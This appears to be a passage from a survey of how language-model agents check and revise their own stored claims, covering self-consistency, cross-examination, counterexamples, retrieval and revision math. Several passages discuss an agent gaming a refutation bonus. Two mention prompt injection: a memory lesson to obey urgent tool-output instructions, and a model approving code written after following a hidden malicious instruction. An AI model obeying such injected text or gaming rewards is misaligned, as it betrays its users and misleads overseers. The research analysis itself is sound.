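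Every model got the first question right. After the withdrawal, average accuracy was 93.1% where the answer should change and 46.7% where it should not. The 93.1% is weaker evidence of correct reasoning than it looks, because a model that simply eliminated B and chose the best remaining candidate would score 100% where the answer should change and 0% where it should not. Some written explanations showed this mistake, comparing only the remaining candidates as if losing priority had disqualified B.

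Letting the models write a brief reason first raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Telling them to review the remaining evidence added only 3.2 points on average across four sets of tasks, and a general request to be accurate added 1.4. Further training on examples of the simple task gave five models an average gain of 44.5 points where the answer should stay the same. But it added only two to six points on the other three sets, which covered logic problems and simple stories, so the models may have learned the task more than the general principle.

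This kind of error is a serious problem for self-falsification because an agent could correctly refute one claim and then discard a sound conclusion that had other support. The tasks have short, fixed answers, and all ten models have at most 32 billion parameters, so larger models may do better. Park and colleagues suggest that external memory and symbolic reasoning could help by making the dependencies explicit, as Doyle's lists of justifications did.

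### Mistakes that the record keeps alive

Tracking the support for a claim doesn't help if the agent invented that support. The agents in Dixit and colleagues' study whose stored diagnoses never mentioned the right object used a method called Reflexion. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its diagnoses were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulator showed it the correct task at the start of every attempt. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation.

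They detected it by looking for repeated diagnoses. The agent failed at least once in 50 environments, and 16 of these were "frozen", meaning that at least half of the diagnoses after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. To test whether the notes did harm, the researchers reran those 16 environments and wiped the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of them on the first try, whereas with its notes it had needed seven and eight attempts. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts even without notes, so the direct evidence of harm comes from two environments.

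The simulator had reported only that the agent failed, and the model made up the reason. To fix this, the researchers used a small program to search the log for actions that returned "Nothing happens" and actions repeated in a loop, then give the model these failures along with the task text. The share of diagnoses mentioning the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the average rate of near-copies fell from 0.64 to 0.10. The agent still solved only three of the 16 tasks.

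A diagnosis can name the right object and still be wrong about what happened. The original runs used GPT-3.5. When the researchers switched to the newer GPT-4o-mini, all 142 diagnoses named the right object, but the agent solved only two tasks. The remedy still applies to a claim record. Software should copy what the agent observed into the support field, and the agent's explanation should be a separate claim that the agent can test.

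### Testing an entry before storing it

The falsification gate of Tang and colleagues goes further and keeps a lesson out of memory until attempts to refute it have failed. In one entry about flights, the condition is that the user wants a round trip and has given the origin, destination and dates. The instruction is to select "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching. The expected effect is a search containing both dates, and the check is a program that reads the booking database.

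By default, a lesson must raise the average score by at least three percentage points on eight tasks it should help with. It can lower the average score by no more than one point on 16 tasks the agent could already solve, and it can fail on no more than 5% of 16 tasks that might show it is too broad. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so the 5% limit allows no failures.

A lesson about calendars shows how the gate handles a rule that is useful but too broad. The lesson was to edit the existing event whenever a request mentions "reschedule". This raised scores on the target tasks by 10.4 points but failed three of the 16 counterexample tests, some of which asked for a second event or a cancellation. The system narrowed the condition to cases with exactly one matching event and an explicit request to change its time. This reduced the gain to 7.6 points but eliminated the failures, and the system saved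 the lesson to memory. It rejected outright another lesson, to obey urgent instructions that appear in a tool's output, which helped on some target tasks but failed five of the 16 counterexample tests.

In one run, the gate accepted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. The rejected lessons included 101 that had helped enough on the target tasks but failed an average of 22.8% of the counterexample tests. A system that checked only whether a lesson helped would have stored all 101.

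Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The share of stored lessons that proved harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6% without the counterexample tests, and to 9.4% when a language model's judgement replaced the outside checks. It rose most, to 11.3%, when the agent wrote its lessons as free text instead of in four parts. This last result is the best experimental evidence that the form of an entry matters, although it concerns lessons, not factual claims.

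A lesson that goes wrong in 10% of such cases would still pass 16 independent tests about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). The system lowers that chance by choosing tests likely to break the lesson. Tang and colleagues prove a statistical guarantee for a stricter gate that accounts for the small number of tests, but their default gate uses the raw failure rates.

When the system retires a stored lesson, it moves the lesson to an archive that the agent does not use to choose actions. A record of factual claims needs the same separation. A refuted claim that stays among the agent's current notes can mislead it again, as happened with the tomato. If the agent deletes the claim, nobody can verify the refutation or count the agent's false claims.

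## Searching for refutations, inside the record and outside it

An agent with a good record of its claims still has to find out which ones are false. It can search inside the record, by asking itself the same questions again or comparing entries with one another, or it can use an outside check. Searching inside the record is easy to automate because it needs only the model. But it works by finding disagreement, so it can't find an error if the model always agrees with itself about it.

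### Asking the same question again

A language model chooses its words partly at random. If someone asks it twice where an obscure footballer was born, it may name two different towns. If its training text often mentioned the birthplace, it'll probably name the same town both times. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this tendency into a test:

1. The model writes a passage.
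2. It writes 20 more passages in answer to the same request, with the randomness turned up.
3. For each sentence of the first passage, a model reads the 20 others one at a time and answers whether each of them supports the sentence.
4. The share of "no" answers is the sentence's score. A high score suggests that the model made the sentence up.

Manakul and colleagues tried this on 238 passages that GPT-3 had written, mostly about people with Wikipedia articles. Human annotators found something false in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The method's ranking of the sentences scored 93.4, on a scale where a random ranking scores 73 and a perfect one scores 100. In a harder test, the researchers left out the passages that were invented from start to finish and used the method to pick out the wholly invented sentences in the rest. It scored 53.2, against 29.7 for a random ranking.

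The researchers also replaced the 20 extra passages with the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article. The score on the harder test rose to 65.3, so one outside paragraph helped more than the model's 20 passages. GPT-3 is long obsolete and these scores are dated, but the method still rests on the same assumption, that a model's answers vary when it doesn't know.

This example uses invented numbers to show what happens when that assumption is only partly true. An agent's record holds 1,000 claims, 800 true and 200 false. The model repeats true claims on only 95% of re-asks, because it sometimes makes a mistake or words the answer differently. Of the false claims, 120 are stable misconceptions, which it also repeats on 95% of re-asks, and 80 are guesses, which it repeats on 30%. The agent keeps re-asking about each claim until it gets a different answer, then flags the claim.

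| Re-ask | False claims newly flagged | True claims newly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 40 |
| 2 | 23 | 38 |
| 3 | 10 | 36 |
| 4 | 7 | 34 |
| 5 | 5 | 33 |
| Total | 107 | 181 |

The first re-ask works well, since most of the claims it flags are false. By the fifth, no guesses are left to flag, and about six of every seven new flags are on true claims. Of the 120 misconceptions, 93 are still in the record, unflagged.

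The agent can reduce false alarms by re-asking five times about every claim and flagging only those that at least three of the five answers fail to repeat. It would then flag 67 of the 80 guesses and about one true claim, but practically none of the 120 misconceptions. The model repeats misconceptions exactly as reliably as it repeats the truth, so no rule for counting the answers can separate the two.

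### Comparing claims with one another

A contradiction gives the agent two specific sentences to look into, whereas re-asking yields a score. *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2023) introduces a procedure that provokes contradictions and then removes them. In one example, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955 in the United States. The procedure kept the subject and verb, blanked out the rest, and had the model write a new ending. This time the model wrote that he was born in 1960. The procedure then used a second prompt to check whether the two sentences contradicted each other and a third to have the model remove the conflicting information. This left only the statement that Freeman was born in the United States.

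Freeman was born in 1957, so both dates were wrong. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs, both sentences were false. An agent that resolved each contradiction by keeping the more plausible claim would therefore often keep a false one. This procedure deletes the disputed detail instead, which is safer but makes the record vaguer.

The procedure provoked contradictions for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences. When ChatGPT was the detector, 84% of the pairs it flagged were contradictory, and it caught 83% of the contradictory pairs. The 83% is a share of the contradictions provoked, not of all ChatGPT's errors, and Mündler and colleagues concede that a model can be consistently wrong. They also point out that the procedure can flag claims that are hard to look up. Annotators could not settle 35.2% of the contradictions using Wikipedia or a web search, so for those claims a contradiction may be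 the only warning available.

Models have since become good at recognising a contradiction when shown one. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash label each document in a set as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Over 2,293 cases, the model found 90% of those in which some documents supported the claim and others contradicted it, and 98% of the conflicts it reported were real. The researchers examined 50 of its errors and traced 28 to mistakes in the answer key. Many of the test documents had blatant alterations, such as a wrong founding year for a university, so contradictions in real records will be harder to recognise.

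The larger difficulty for a claim record is deciding what to compare. Mündler and colleagues compared two sentences written for the same place in a text, but an agent has to compare entries it wrote weeks apart about different things. A thousand claims form 499,500 pairs, and checking every pair would still miss a three-way contradiction like the one over server K. The same claims form about 166 million groups of three, so in practice the agent has to collect the entries that mention K and read them together. Limiting each entry to one claim makes it easier to test but spreads a contradiction across more entries.

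### Cross-examination

Questioning a model can also elicit new claims that help test an earlier one. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) modelled their method on the cross-examination of a witness. An examiner model questions the model that made a claim and may ask follow-up questions for up to five turns. The examiner then decides whether the claim is correct. The same model can play both roles under different instructions.

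One claim was that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to wear a beard. The examiner asked who Augustus was, whether Roman emperors commonly wore beards, and whether any records or paintings show him with one. The model replied that beards were not common among emperors and that it knew of no such record, and the examiner rejected the claim.

When ChatGPT served as both the examiner and the model being examined, the examiner caught 71% to 77% of the false claims on four sets of factual questions, and 75% to 85% of the claims it rejected were false. When the researchers only asked the model whether it was sure, it gave up 18% to 36% of its false claims. The model had information that counted against its own claims, but asking whether it was sure usually did not bring that information out.

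This improves on re-asking because it can expose some stable misconceptions. A model might say that Augustus had a beard every time it is asked, yet give answers about emperors in general that conflict with that claim. The method works better the more isolated the error is. If the payments agent got all its beliefs about the cluster from an inventory that was a year out of date, it would answer every question about server K consistently and wrongly, and an examiner that had read the same inventory would accept the answers.

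### Finding a counterexample

An agent can refute a general claim with a single counterexample. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, tested whether models could find counterexamples to the claim that a computer program is correct. They collected 324 incorrect programs that people had submitted to programming contests. For each one, the model had to produce an input that obeyed the rules of the problem and made the program give a wrong answer. A script checked each input by running the faulty program and a correct one on it and comparing the results.

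The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, broke just under 9% of the programs, although, judging by its contest rating, it could solve about 49% of the same problems. Showing it a correct program raised its score only from 8.6% to 9.3%. The researchers had made the test hard by removing every program that simple random testing could break.

In one variation, the researchers told the models to write a slow, simple program, compare it with the faulty one on random inputs, and stop at the first difference. On average, 35% of these searches ended in an invalid counterexample, usually because the model's own program was wrong. If an agent earned a refutation bonus whenever its test contradicted a claim, many of its bonuses would come from errors in the test.

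These results are from February 2025, and models now find counterexamples that people had failed to find for decades. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes a model trained to write counterexamples that a computer can verify. It clearly outperformed earlier models on 1,058 textbook problems. The Chinese news report *87年的数学猜想被AI轻松推翻，意味着什么* (观察者网, 2026) recounts a much more famous case. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge asked Anthropic's model Claude Fable for a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939.

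The conjecture concerns rules that move every point of a space to a new position by means of polynomials. If such a rule changes volumes by the same non-zero factor everywhere, the conjecture implies that it never sends two points to the same place. Claude Fable's rule sends the point (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R). With u standing for 1 + xy, the three new coordinates are

P = u³z + (3u + 1)uy²

Q = y + 3xu²z + 3(3u + 1)xy²

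R = x(2 − 3xy − x²z)

The factor is −2 everywhere, so the rule doubles volumes and reverses orientation. Yet it sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0). A reader can check this by hand in minutes, although mathematicians had searched for 87 years.

A random sample of conjectures gives a better picture of typical counterexamples than famous successes do. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026) drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and gave them to three GPT models in turn, each later model receiving only those still unresolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh copy of the same model accepted 84% of these, but no expert reviewed them, so the study doesn't establish how many conjectures were refuted.

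About 60% of the accepted counterexamples from the first two models were objects that a specialist would routinely try. Many exploited loose wording, such as the trivial group, which has one element, and a graph with a single point. The people who wrote those conjectures had probably assumed that such cases didn't count. The models had been instructed to read each conjecture as its authors intended, but in some answers they noted that the counterexample refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated". A refutation bonus would reward these as much as a discovery. An agent searching its own record would find the easiest bonuses in its most carelessly worded claims, and correcting the wording would teach it little about servers.

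No program can settle whether a counterexample is valid if the claim is about what a word means. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models attack and repair definitions of 20 everyday concepts. One copy of a model described a case that the current definition got wrong, another copy amended the definition, and the cycle repeated. For example, when a game was defined as an activity done for fun, a model objected that a stressed professional may play poker without enjoying it. Everyone who judged this counterexample accepted it.

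Five people with philosophical training judged 60 counterexamples by Claude Opus 4.5 and accepted 32% on average. Opus accepted 60% of the same ones. Some of the gap may come from Opus favoring its own work, and some reflects real uncertainty, since the five people often disagreed with one another. But in 96 of the 108 cases where Opus and an individual judge disagreed, Opus accepted a counterexample that the judge rejected. If Opus decided which refutations earned a bonus, it would reward nearly twice as many as these judges would.

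The attacks also got worse as the game went on. In a version with three different models and 50 rounds, the share of counterexamples that Opus judged valid fell from 48% to 9%. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95, but their accuracy, also judged by Opus, stopped improving after the second round. Drucker and Mahowald asked for a counterexample in every round, so the models kept producing them after they ran out of good ones, and each bad one prompted another needless repair. The illustration with 1,000 claims has the same pattern. An agent that searches its record every night needs to be able to report that it found nothing without being penalized.

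### Looking for documents that disagree

An agent can look for evidence against a claim in text that it didn't write. Ordinary search is poorly suited to this because it looks for pages that match the query. A search for the health benefits of eating glass, for example, may return jokes or debunked myths that seem to support the idea. *FVA-RAG* (Ravishankara, 2025) describes a system that searches twice. It first retrieves documents on the question and drafts an answer from them, then writes new queries to find evidence that would refute the draft. A separate program estimates how strongly each passage from the second search contradicts the draft. If any passage scores 0.5 or more, the system rewrites the answer using the new evidence.

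One question was whether doctors recommend defibrillation for a patient whose heart has flatlined. The draft answer was yes, as television dramas suggest. The second search found medical guidelines that recommend against it. Asking the model again would probably not have caught this error, because a model tends to repeat a myth that is common in its training text.

Ravishankara tested the system on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The system answered about 80% correctly, while two other methods that check retrieved evidence scored 71% to 74% with the same model and search limit. In one comparison, it correctly answered 124 questions that the other method got wrong, and got 60 wrong that the other method answered correctly. These results compare finished systems, so they don't show how often the second search turned a correct draft answer into a wrong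 one. An agent would need to know that rate before using the second search on its own record.

Some of the interventions may have achieved little. When Ravishankara reran the test with documents that contained more counter-evidence, the system overturned 239 drafts instead of 200, but the number of correct answers rose only from 652 to 654. Since a single passage is enough to overturn a draft, the rule resembles flagging a claim after getting one different answer when the question is asked again, and it's likely to produce more false alarms as the agent reads more.

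Liu and colleagues did measure the damage, in an experiment where a model read ten documents from a Google search and chose between two answers to a TruthfulQA question. Their procedure broke the model's response into claims, identified those that some documents supported and others contradicted, and reported the conflicts to the model, which then answered again. The last two columns of the table cover only the questions where the procedure found a conflict.

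| Model | Accuracy at first | Told to weigh the evidence | After conflict report | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% | 37 of 50 | 5 of 171 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% | 16 of 43 | 8 of 207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% | 25 of 39 | 7 of 182 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% | 20 of 41 | 3 of 184 |

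On these questions the recovery rate was between 37% and 74% and the harm rate between 1.6% and 3.9%. Every model gained, which is a good result, but the test made it easier to achieve. There were only two options, so a model that abandoned a wrong answer automatically landed on the right one, whereas an agent that gives up "version 3" still has to find the true version. Also, for three of the models, roughly half or more of the gain came from the instruction to weigh the evidence carefully, without any report of conflicts. The comparison doesn't show how much of the rest came from the reports and how much from having a second attempt.

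The spoiled answers show the limits of using documents as an outside check. Asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore, one model correctly answered that only importing and selling it are illegal. The conflict report then pointed it to several documents that wrongly described chewing as an offence, and the model changed its answer. The procedure gives every document equal weight, and having a model rate their trustworthiness beforehand raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy only from 85.03% to 85.19%. If all ten documents repeat the same myth, there is no conflict to report and the error remains, just as a stable misconception remains when the model is asked again.

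### Testing the same claim repeatedly

Some claims need several tests because any one result could be bad luck. But if each test has a 5% chance of wrongly refuting a true claim, an agent that runs up to ten independent tests and stops at the first failure will wrongly refute about 40% of its true claims (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A bonus for refutation would encourage the agent to keep testing until a claim fails. POPPER, which runs a sequence of experiments designed to refute a hypothesis, therefore needs to combine the results in a way that accounts for the number of tests.

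Statisticians have a method for this that resembles a bet. Suppose the agent has recorded that the nightly backup has at most a 10% chance of failing on any night. It starts with a score of 1 and bets that the chance is 30%. After each failure it multiplies the score by 3 (0.3 divided by 0.1), and after each success by about 0.78 (0.7 divided by 0.9). If the claim is true, each night multiplies the score by 1 or less on average, so the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however long the agent keeps watching.

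The agent can therefore refute the claim when the score reaches 20, and it will wrongly refute at most 5% of such true claims. Three failures in a row bring the score to 27, which is enough. Three failures and two successes bring it to about 16, so the agent has to keep watching. It can look at the score every morning without weakening this guarantee, but it has to set each bet before the result comes in. The guarantee applies to each claim separately, so an agent that tests 800 true claims could still wrongly refute up to 40 of them on average.

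### What each search can catch

| Search | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses | Usual source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-asking | Guesses that vary | Anything the model always repeats | Slips and changes of wording |
| Comparing entries | Claims that clash with other entries | False claims that nothing in the record opposes | Entries about different dates or conditions |
| Cross-examination | Claims that don't fit the model's other beliefs | Errors that its other beliefs share | Mistaken answers to the questions |
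| Counterexamples | General claims with a testable exception | Claims whose exceptions are too hard to find | Loose wording or a faulty test |
| Counter-evidence in documents | Misconceptions that some source corrects | Myths the sources share, and facts nobody has published | Misleading sources |
| Measurement or experiment | Errors about anything the agent can observe | Errors that the test isn't sensitive to | Chance, or a broken instrument |

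Which outside search is worth running depends on the claim. The payments agent has to log in to server K to check its database version, because no document on the web gives it. For a question about the law on chewing gum, the agent needs a reliable text instead. The test field of the record is the natural place to decide in advance which search to run.

Outside checks usually take more work than asking the model a second question, though inside searches also take computation. Mündler and colleagues' detection step used 79 times as much text as writing the original description. An agent that can make only a limited number of outside checks can use the inside search to choose which claims to check. In the illustration, the first re-ask flagged 102 claims. Checking those against the world would find 62 errors, whereas checking 102 claims at random would find about 20. The 898 unflagged claims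 still contain 138 errors, 114 of them stable misconceptions. Re-asking gives the agent almost no help in finding these misconceptions, so it has to reserve some outside checks for unflagged claims.

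## Deciding whether to revise: when a second look helps and when it hurts

The agent's searches give it a list of suspect claims, some of which are true. If it revises them all, it will correct some errors and introduce others. Whether the record improves depends on three quantities: the initial accuracy (the share of answers that are right before revision), the recovery rate (the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right) and the harm rate (the share of initially right answers that revision makes wrong).

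### The break-even point

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and then revises its answers with a recovery rate of 35% and a harm rate of 5%. If it starts at 60% accuracy, it has 400 wrong answers and 600 right ones. Revision repairs 140 of the wrong answers and spoils 30 of the right ones, so accuracy rises by 11 points to 71%. If the model starts at 95%, it has only 50 wrong answers to repair and 950 right ones to spoil. On average it repairs 17.5 and spoils 47.5, so accuracy falls by 3 points to 92%. In general:

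change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate

The change is zero when the two products are equal, which happens at

break-even accuracy = recovery rate ÷ (recovery rate + harm rate)

With these rates, the break-even accuracy is 0.35 ÷ 0.40, or 87.5%. Revision helps a model that starts below this point and hurts one that starts above it. The break-even point depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so rates of 7% and 1% give the same result, although fewer answers change. As models improve, revision has to become more selective. At 99% accuracy, it helps only if the recovery rate is more than 99 times the harm rate.

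*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) studied 29 models. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-70B answered the 3,270 yes-or-no questions in BoolQ, a reading test, then reconsidered each answer with no new information.

| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 2,762 | 159 | 2,921 |
| Wrong at first | 122 | 227 | 349 |

The recovery rate was 35.0% (122 of 349) and the harm rate 5.4% (159 of 2,921), almost the same as in the example. These rates put the break-even point at 86.5%. The model started above it, at 89.3%, so revising lowered its accuracy. Repairs added 3.7 points and damage removed 4.9, for a net loss of 1.1 points before the figures were rounded. The formula had to match this result because it only counts the answers in the four groups, but it shows how a model can repair more than a third of its errors and still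 end up less accurate.

An agent could apply the same rule to a single claim, using its recorded confidence in place of the initial accuracy. With a break-even point of 87.5%, it would revise a claim held with 80% confidence and leave alone one held with 95%. This only works if its confidence is accurate, meaning that about 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true, and if the two rates are the same at both confidence levels.

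### Revising again and again

An agent that searches its record every night revises many times. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what happens if the two rates stay the same in every round. Each round keeps the right answers that revision doesn't spoil and adds the wrong ones that it repairs:

new accuracy = old accuracy × (1 − harm rate) + (1 − old accuracy) × recovery rate

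Accuracy stays the same from round to round only at the break-even point. At any other accuracy, each round multiplies the distance from that point by 1 − recovery rate − harm rate, which is 0.6 in the example. A model that starts at 60% is 27.5 points below the break-even point, then 16.5 points below after one round and 9.9 after two. A model that starts at 95% falls toward the same 87.5%.

| Rounds of revision | Starting at 60% | Starting at 95% |
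|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 71.0% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 81.6% | 89.1% |
| 5 | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| 10 | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Yang and colleagues predicted curves like these from a single round of revision, and the predictions were close to the results of five real rounds. They tested eight models and eight sets of questions, though not every combination. They also gave Llama 3 8B sets of starting answers ranging from 0% to 100% correct, and its accuracy settled at the same value each time. When they asked the same model "Are you sure?" about its answers to school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell towards a limit below its starting point.

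If the harm rate is zero, accuracy keeps climbing towards 100%, because every repair is permanent. An outside check that recognises right answers reduces the harm rate to zero, since the agent can stop revising an answer once it passes.

Without such a check, the answers keep changing even after accuracy has levelled off. At 87.5% accuracy, an agent with 1,000 claims would correct about 44 false claims each night and make about 44 true ones false. If it earned a bonus for every false claim it refuted, it could collect about 44 bonuses a night indefinitely, all for genuine errors, without becoming more accurate.

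The weak point of this theory is its assumption that the rates are constant. In these experiments the model saw only its latest answer in each round, so its chance of correcting any particular answer plausibly stayed the same. The average recovery rate can still fall, because the easy repairs happen first. In the earlier example of 200 false claims, 80 are guesses and 120 are stable misconceptions. Suppose revision repairs 80% of the guesses and 5% of the misconceptions. The first round repairs 70 claims, a recovery rate of 35%. Of the 130 that remain, 114 are misconceptions, so the second round repairs only about 14%. Yang and colleagues found both rates nearly constant for Llama 3 8B, but an agent that has already corrected its careless mistakes shouldn't assume its own rates will stay constant.

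### Finding an error and fixing it

To repair a false claim, the agent has to flag it and then replace it with a true one. The recovery rate is therefore the share of false claims that it flags, multiplied by the share of those that it replaces correctly. To spoil a true claim, it has to flag the claim by mistake and then replace it with a false one. (This leaves out claims that the agent changes without flagging them.)

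Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and fixing them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects that people swap. For four of the tasks, at least three people without special expertise marked the first wrong step, if any, in each solution, and they nearly always agreed. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, identified the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, only 53% of the time.

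The researchers then told PaLM 2 where the mistake was and had it redo the solution from that step. It corrected between 18% and 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when it started again from a randomly chosen step. On most tasks, it also changed fewer right answers to wrong ones when given the location (0% to 11%) than when starting from a random step (7% to 16%). It still lost some right answers because a solution can contain a mistake and reach the right answer anyway.

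Even with this help, there is still a break-even accuracy above which revising hurts. On the task with swapped objects, the recovery rate was 43.9% and the harm rate was 6.7%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that the same procedure would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6% but would lower a 99% accurate model to 92.8%. The 92.8% figure is uncertain because the harm rate is based on only three of 45 correct answers becoming wrong.

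In simulations with error finders of varying quality, the gains from revising exceeded the losses on most tasks once the finder was right about 60% to 70% of the time. No model reached that level across all five tasks combined, although GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo did on some individual tasks. Having the models check each step separately, with written reasoning, didn't solve the problem. It made them much more likely to report a mistake in a solution that had none, probably because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

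These models are now several generations old. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) repeats the test with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and reports that they are starting to find such errors.

False alarms are also the main way models lose right answers on harder material. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave college-level materials science problems to five models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered, looked for problems in its answer and then revised it. Revision improved 233 answers and worsened 342, a net loss of 2.1 points. In 69.6% of the cases where a model lost a right answer, it had criticised something correct and then changed it. Excessive or mistaken rounding was the second most common cause, at 8.7%, and new calculation errors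 caused 6.9%.

When an answer was wrong, the model usually repeated it (56.1%) or moved to a different wrong answer (28.1%). Checking a calculation about steel takes nearly as much knowledge of steel as doing it, so a model that lacks the knowledge is likely to fail at both. Revision lowered scores by 2.6 points on easy problems and 1.1 on hard ones. This fits the break-even formula, since the models had more right answers to lose on the easy problems.

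### What the model's confidence can and can't predict

An agent could avoid some of this damage if it knew in advance which revisions would succeed. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence predicts this. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence in each answer. The researchers then showed the model each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and let the model answer again.

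The model approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it missed most of its errors but rarely rejected a right answer. Intrinsic self-correction raised its accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%, on questions where it had no reasoning to reread. The model changed about half of its wrong answers, including some it had approved, but only about a third of those changes led to the right answer.

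The researchers scored predictions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's stated confidence scored 0.74 at predicting which of its wrong answers it would flag, but only 0.52 at predicting which changes would succeed. They then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just after the end of the answer, and it scored 0.61 at predicting successful changes, which is weak but better than chance. The same method scored 0.77 with a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.86 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. So the model's internal activity contains some information about whether it can fix an error, and this information is missing from its stated confidence. To use it, developers need access to that internal activity and a set of questions with known answers.

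For a claim record, these results suggest that low confidence in a claim is a good reason to doubt it, but not to trust its replacement. An agent can also do something other than replace a claim it doubts. Suppose it flags 70% of its false claims and 10% of its true ones, and half of its replacements are true, counting those that restate the original claim. If it replaces every flagged claim, it corrects 35% of its false claims and makes 5% of its true ones false, the same rates as before. If 950 of its 1,000 claims are true, it flags 95 true claims and 35 false ones, and the accuracy of the record depends on what it does with those 130.

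| What the agent does with flagged claims | True claims in the record | False claims in the record | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 950 | 50 | 95.0% |
| Replaces them from memory | 920 | 80 | 92.0% |
| Withdraws them | 855 | 15 | 98.3% |
| Settles each with a reliable outside check | 985 | 15 | 98.5% |

In this case, withdrawing the flagged claims makes the record more truthful, even though replacing them would make it less truthful. Withdrawing helps whenever the agent flags a larger share of its false claims than of its true ones, however accurate the record already is. It also leaves the agent unable to use 95 true claims. An outside check would recover those, but it takes 130 logins or searches. An agent that can't do them all should keep the unchecked claims and mark them as doubtful.

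### When the model checks its own work

How many errors a model flags also depends on where it finds them. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. If the user's message contained the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, the model would correct it. If its own reply already contained that statement, the model would often simply stop there. Tsui measures the "blind spot" as

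1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without extended reasoning. Lack of knowledge can't explain it, because the model corrects the same error in the other position. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However", don't occur at all in the median example from ordinary collections of model answers. They occur dozens of times in data written by reasoning models, which have little or no blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

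The 64.5% overstates the problem in practice because Tsui planted the errors. Of the errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% when those errors were moved to the user's message. The models may not have known enough to catch the rest. Every test in the benchmark also starts from an error, so the benchmark can't test whether adding "Wait" after a right answer would spoil it, as "Are you sure?" sometimes does.

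Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, included right answers too. They had models write corrections to real software and rate them from 0 to 10, then ran the software's own tests to find out which corrections worked. When a model rated the code in a new conversation, its ratings separated working code from broken code with a score of 0.99 on the same scale from chance to perfect. The score fell to 0.92 when the model rated the code in the conversation where it had written it, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in a single reply. The bias raised the ratings of broken code most, which made errors harder to detect. In another test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve code it had written after following a malicious instruction hidden in the files.

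The bias depended on whether the code appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own output. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, and neither did giving it more room to reason. An agent that keeps claim records can therefore avoid most of the conditions that produced the bias by rereading Monday's claim from a file on Friday, in a new conversation, instead of checking each claim in the same reply that makes it.

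Not all leniency hides errors in this way. A checker has a threshold for how suspicious an answer must look before the checker flags it, and some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Raising the threshold lowers both the recovery rate and the harm rate, while improving the checker's ability to tell answers apart can raise the recovery rate without raising the harm rate. Prompts often affect mainly the threshold. In Zhang's study, for example, instructions that pushed models harder to change their answers increased damage more than repairs.

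Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, found that a model's previous task can also move the threshold. Three open models judged mathematical solutions that people had verified as correct. When a model had just checked a different solution and responded to a request to repair it, its false alarm rate was 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points lower than after an unrelated exchange of the same length. The rate fell for every model and every wording of the instructions.

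The leniency doesn't depend on having fixed an error, since the earlier solution was often already correct. For one of the three models, though, finding and fixing a real error consistently made the effect larger. The researchers detected no improvement in discrimination. They excluded two other models from the main results because rewording the instructions barely affected them. One of those became slightly stricter after a repair.

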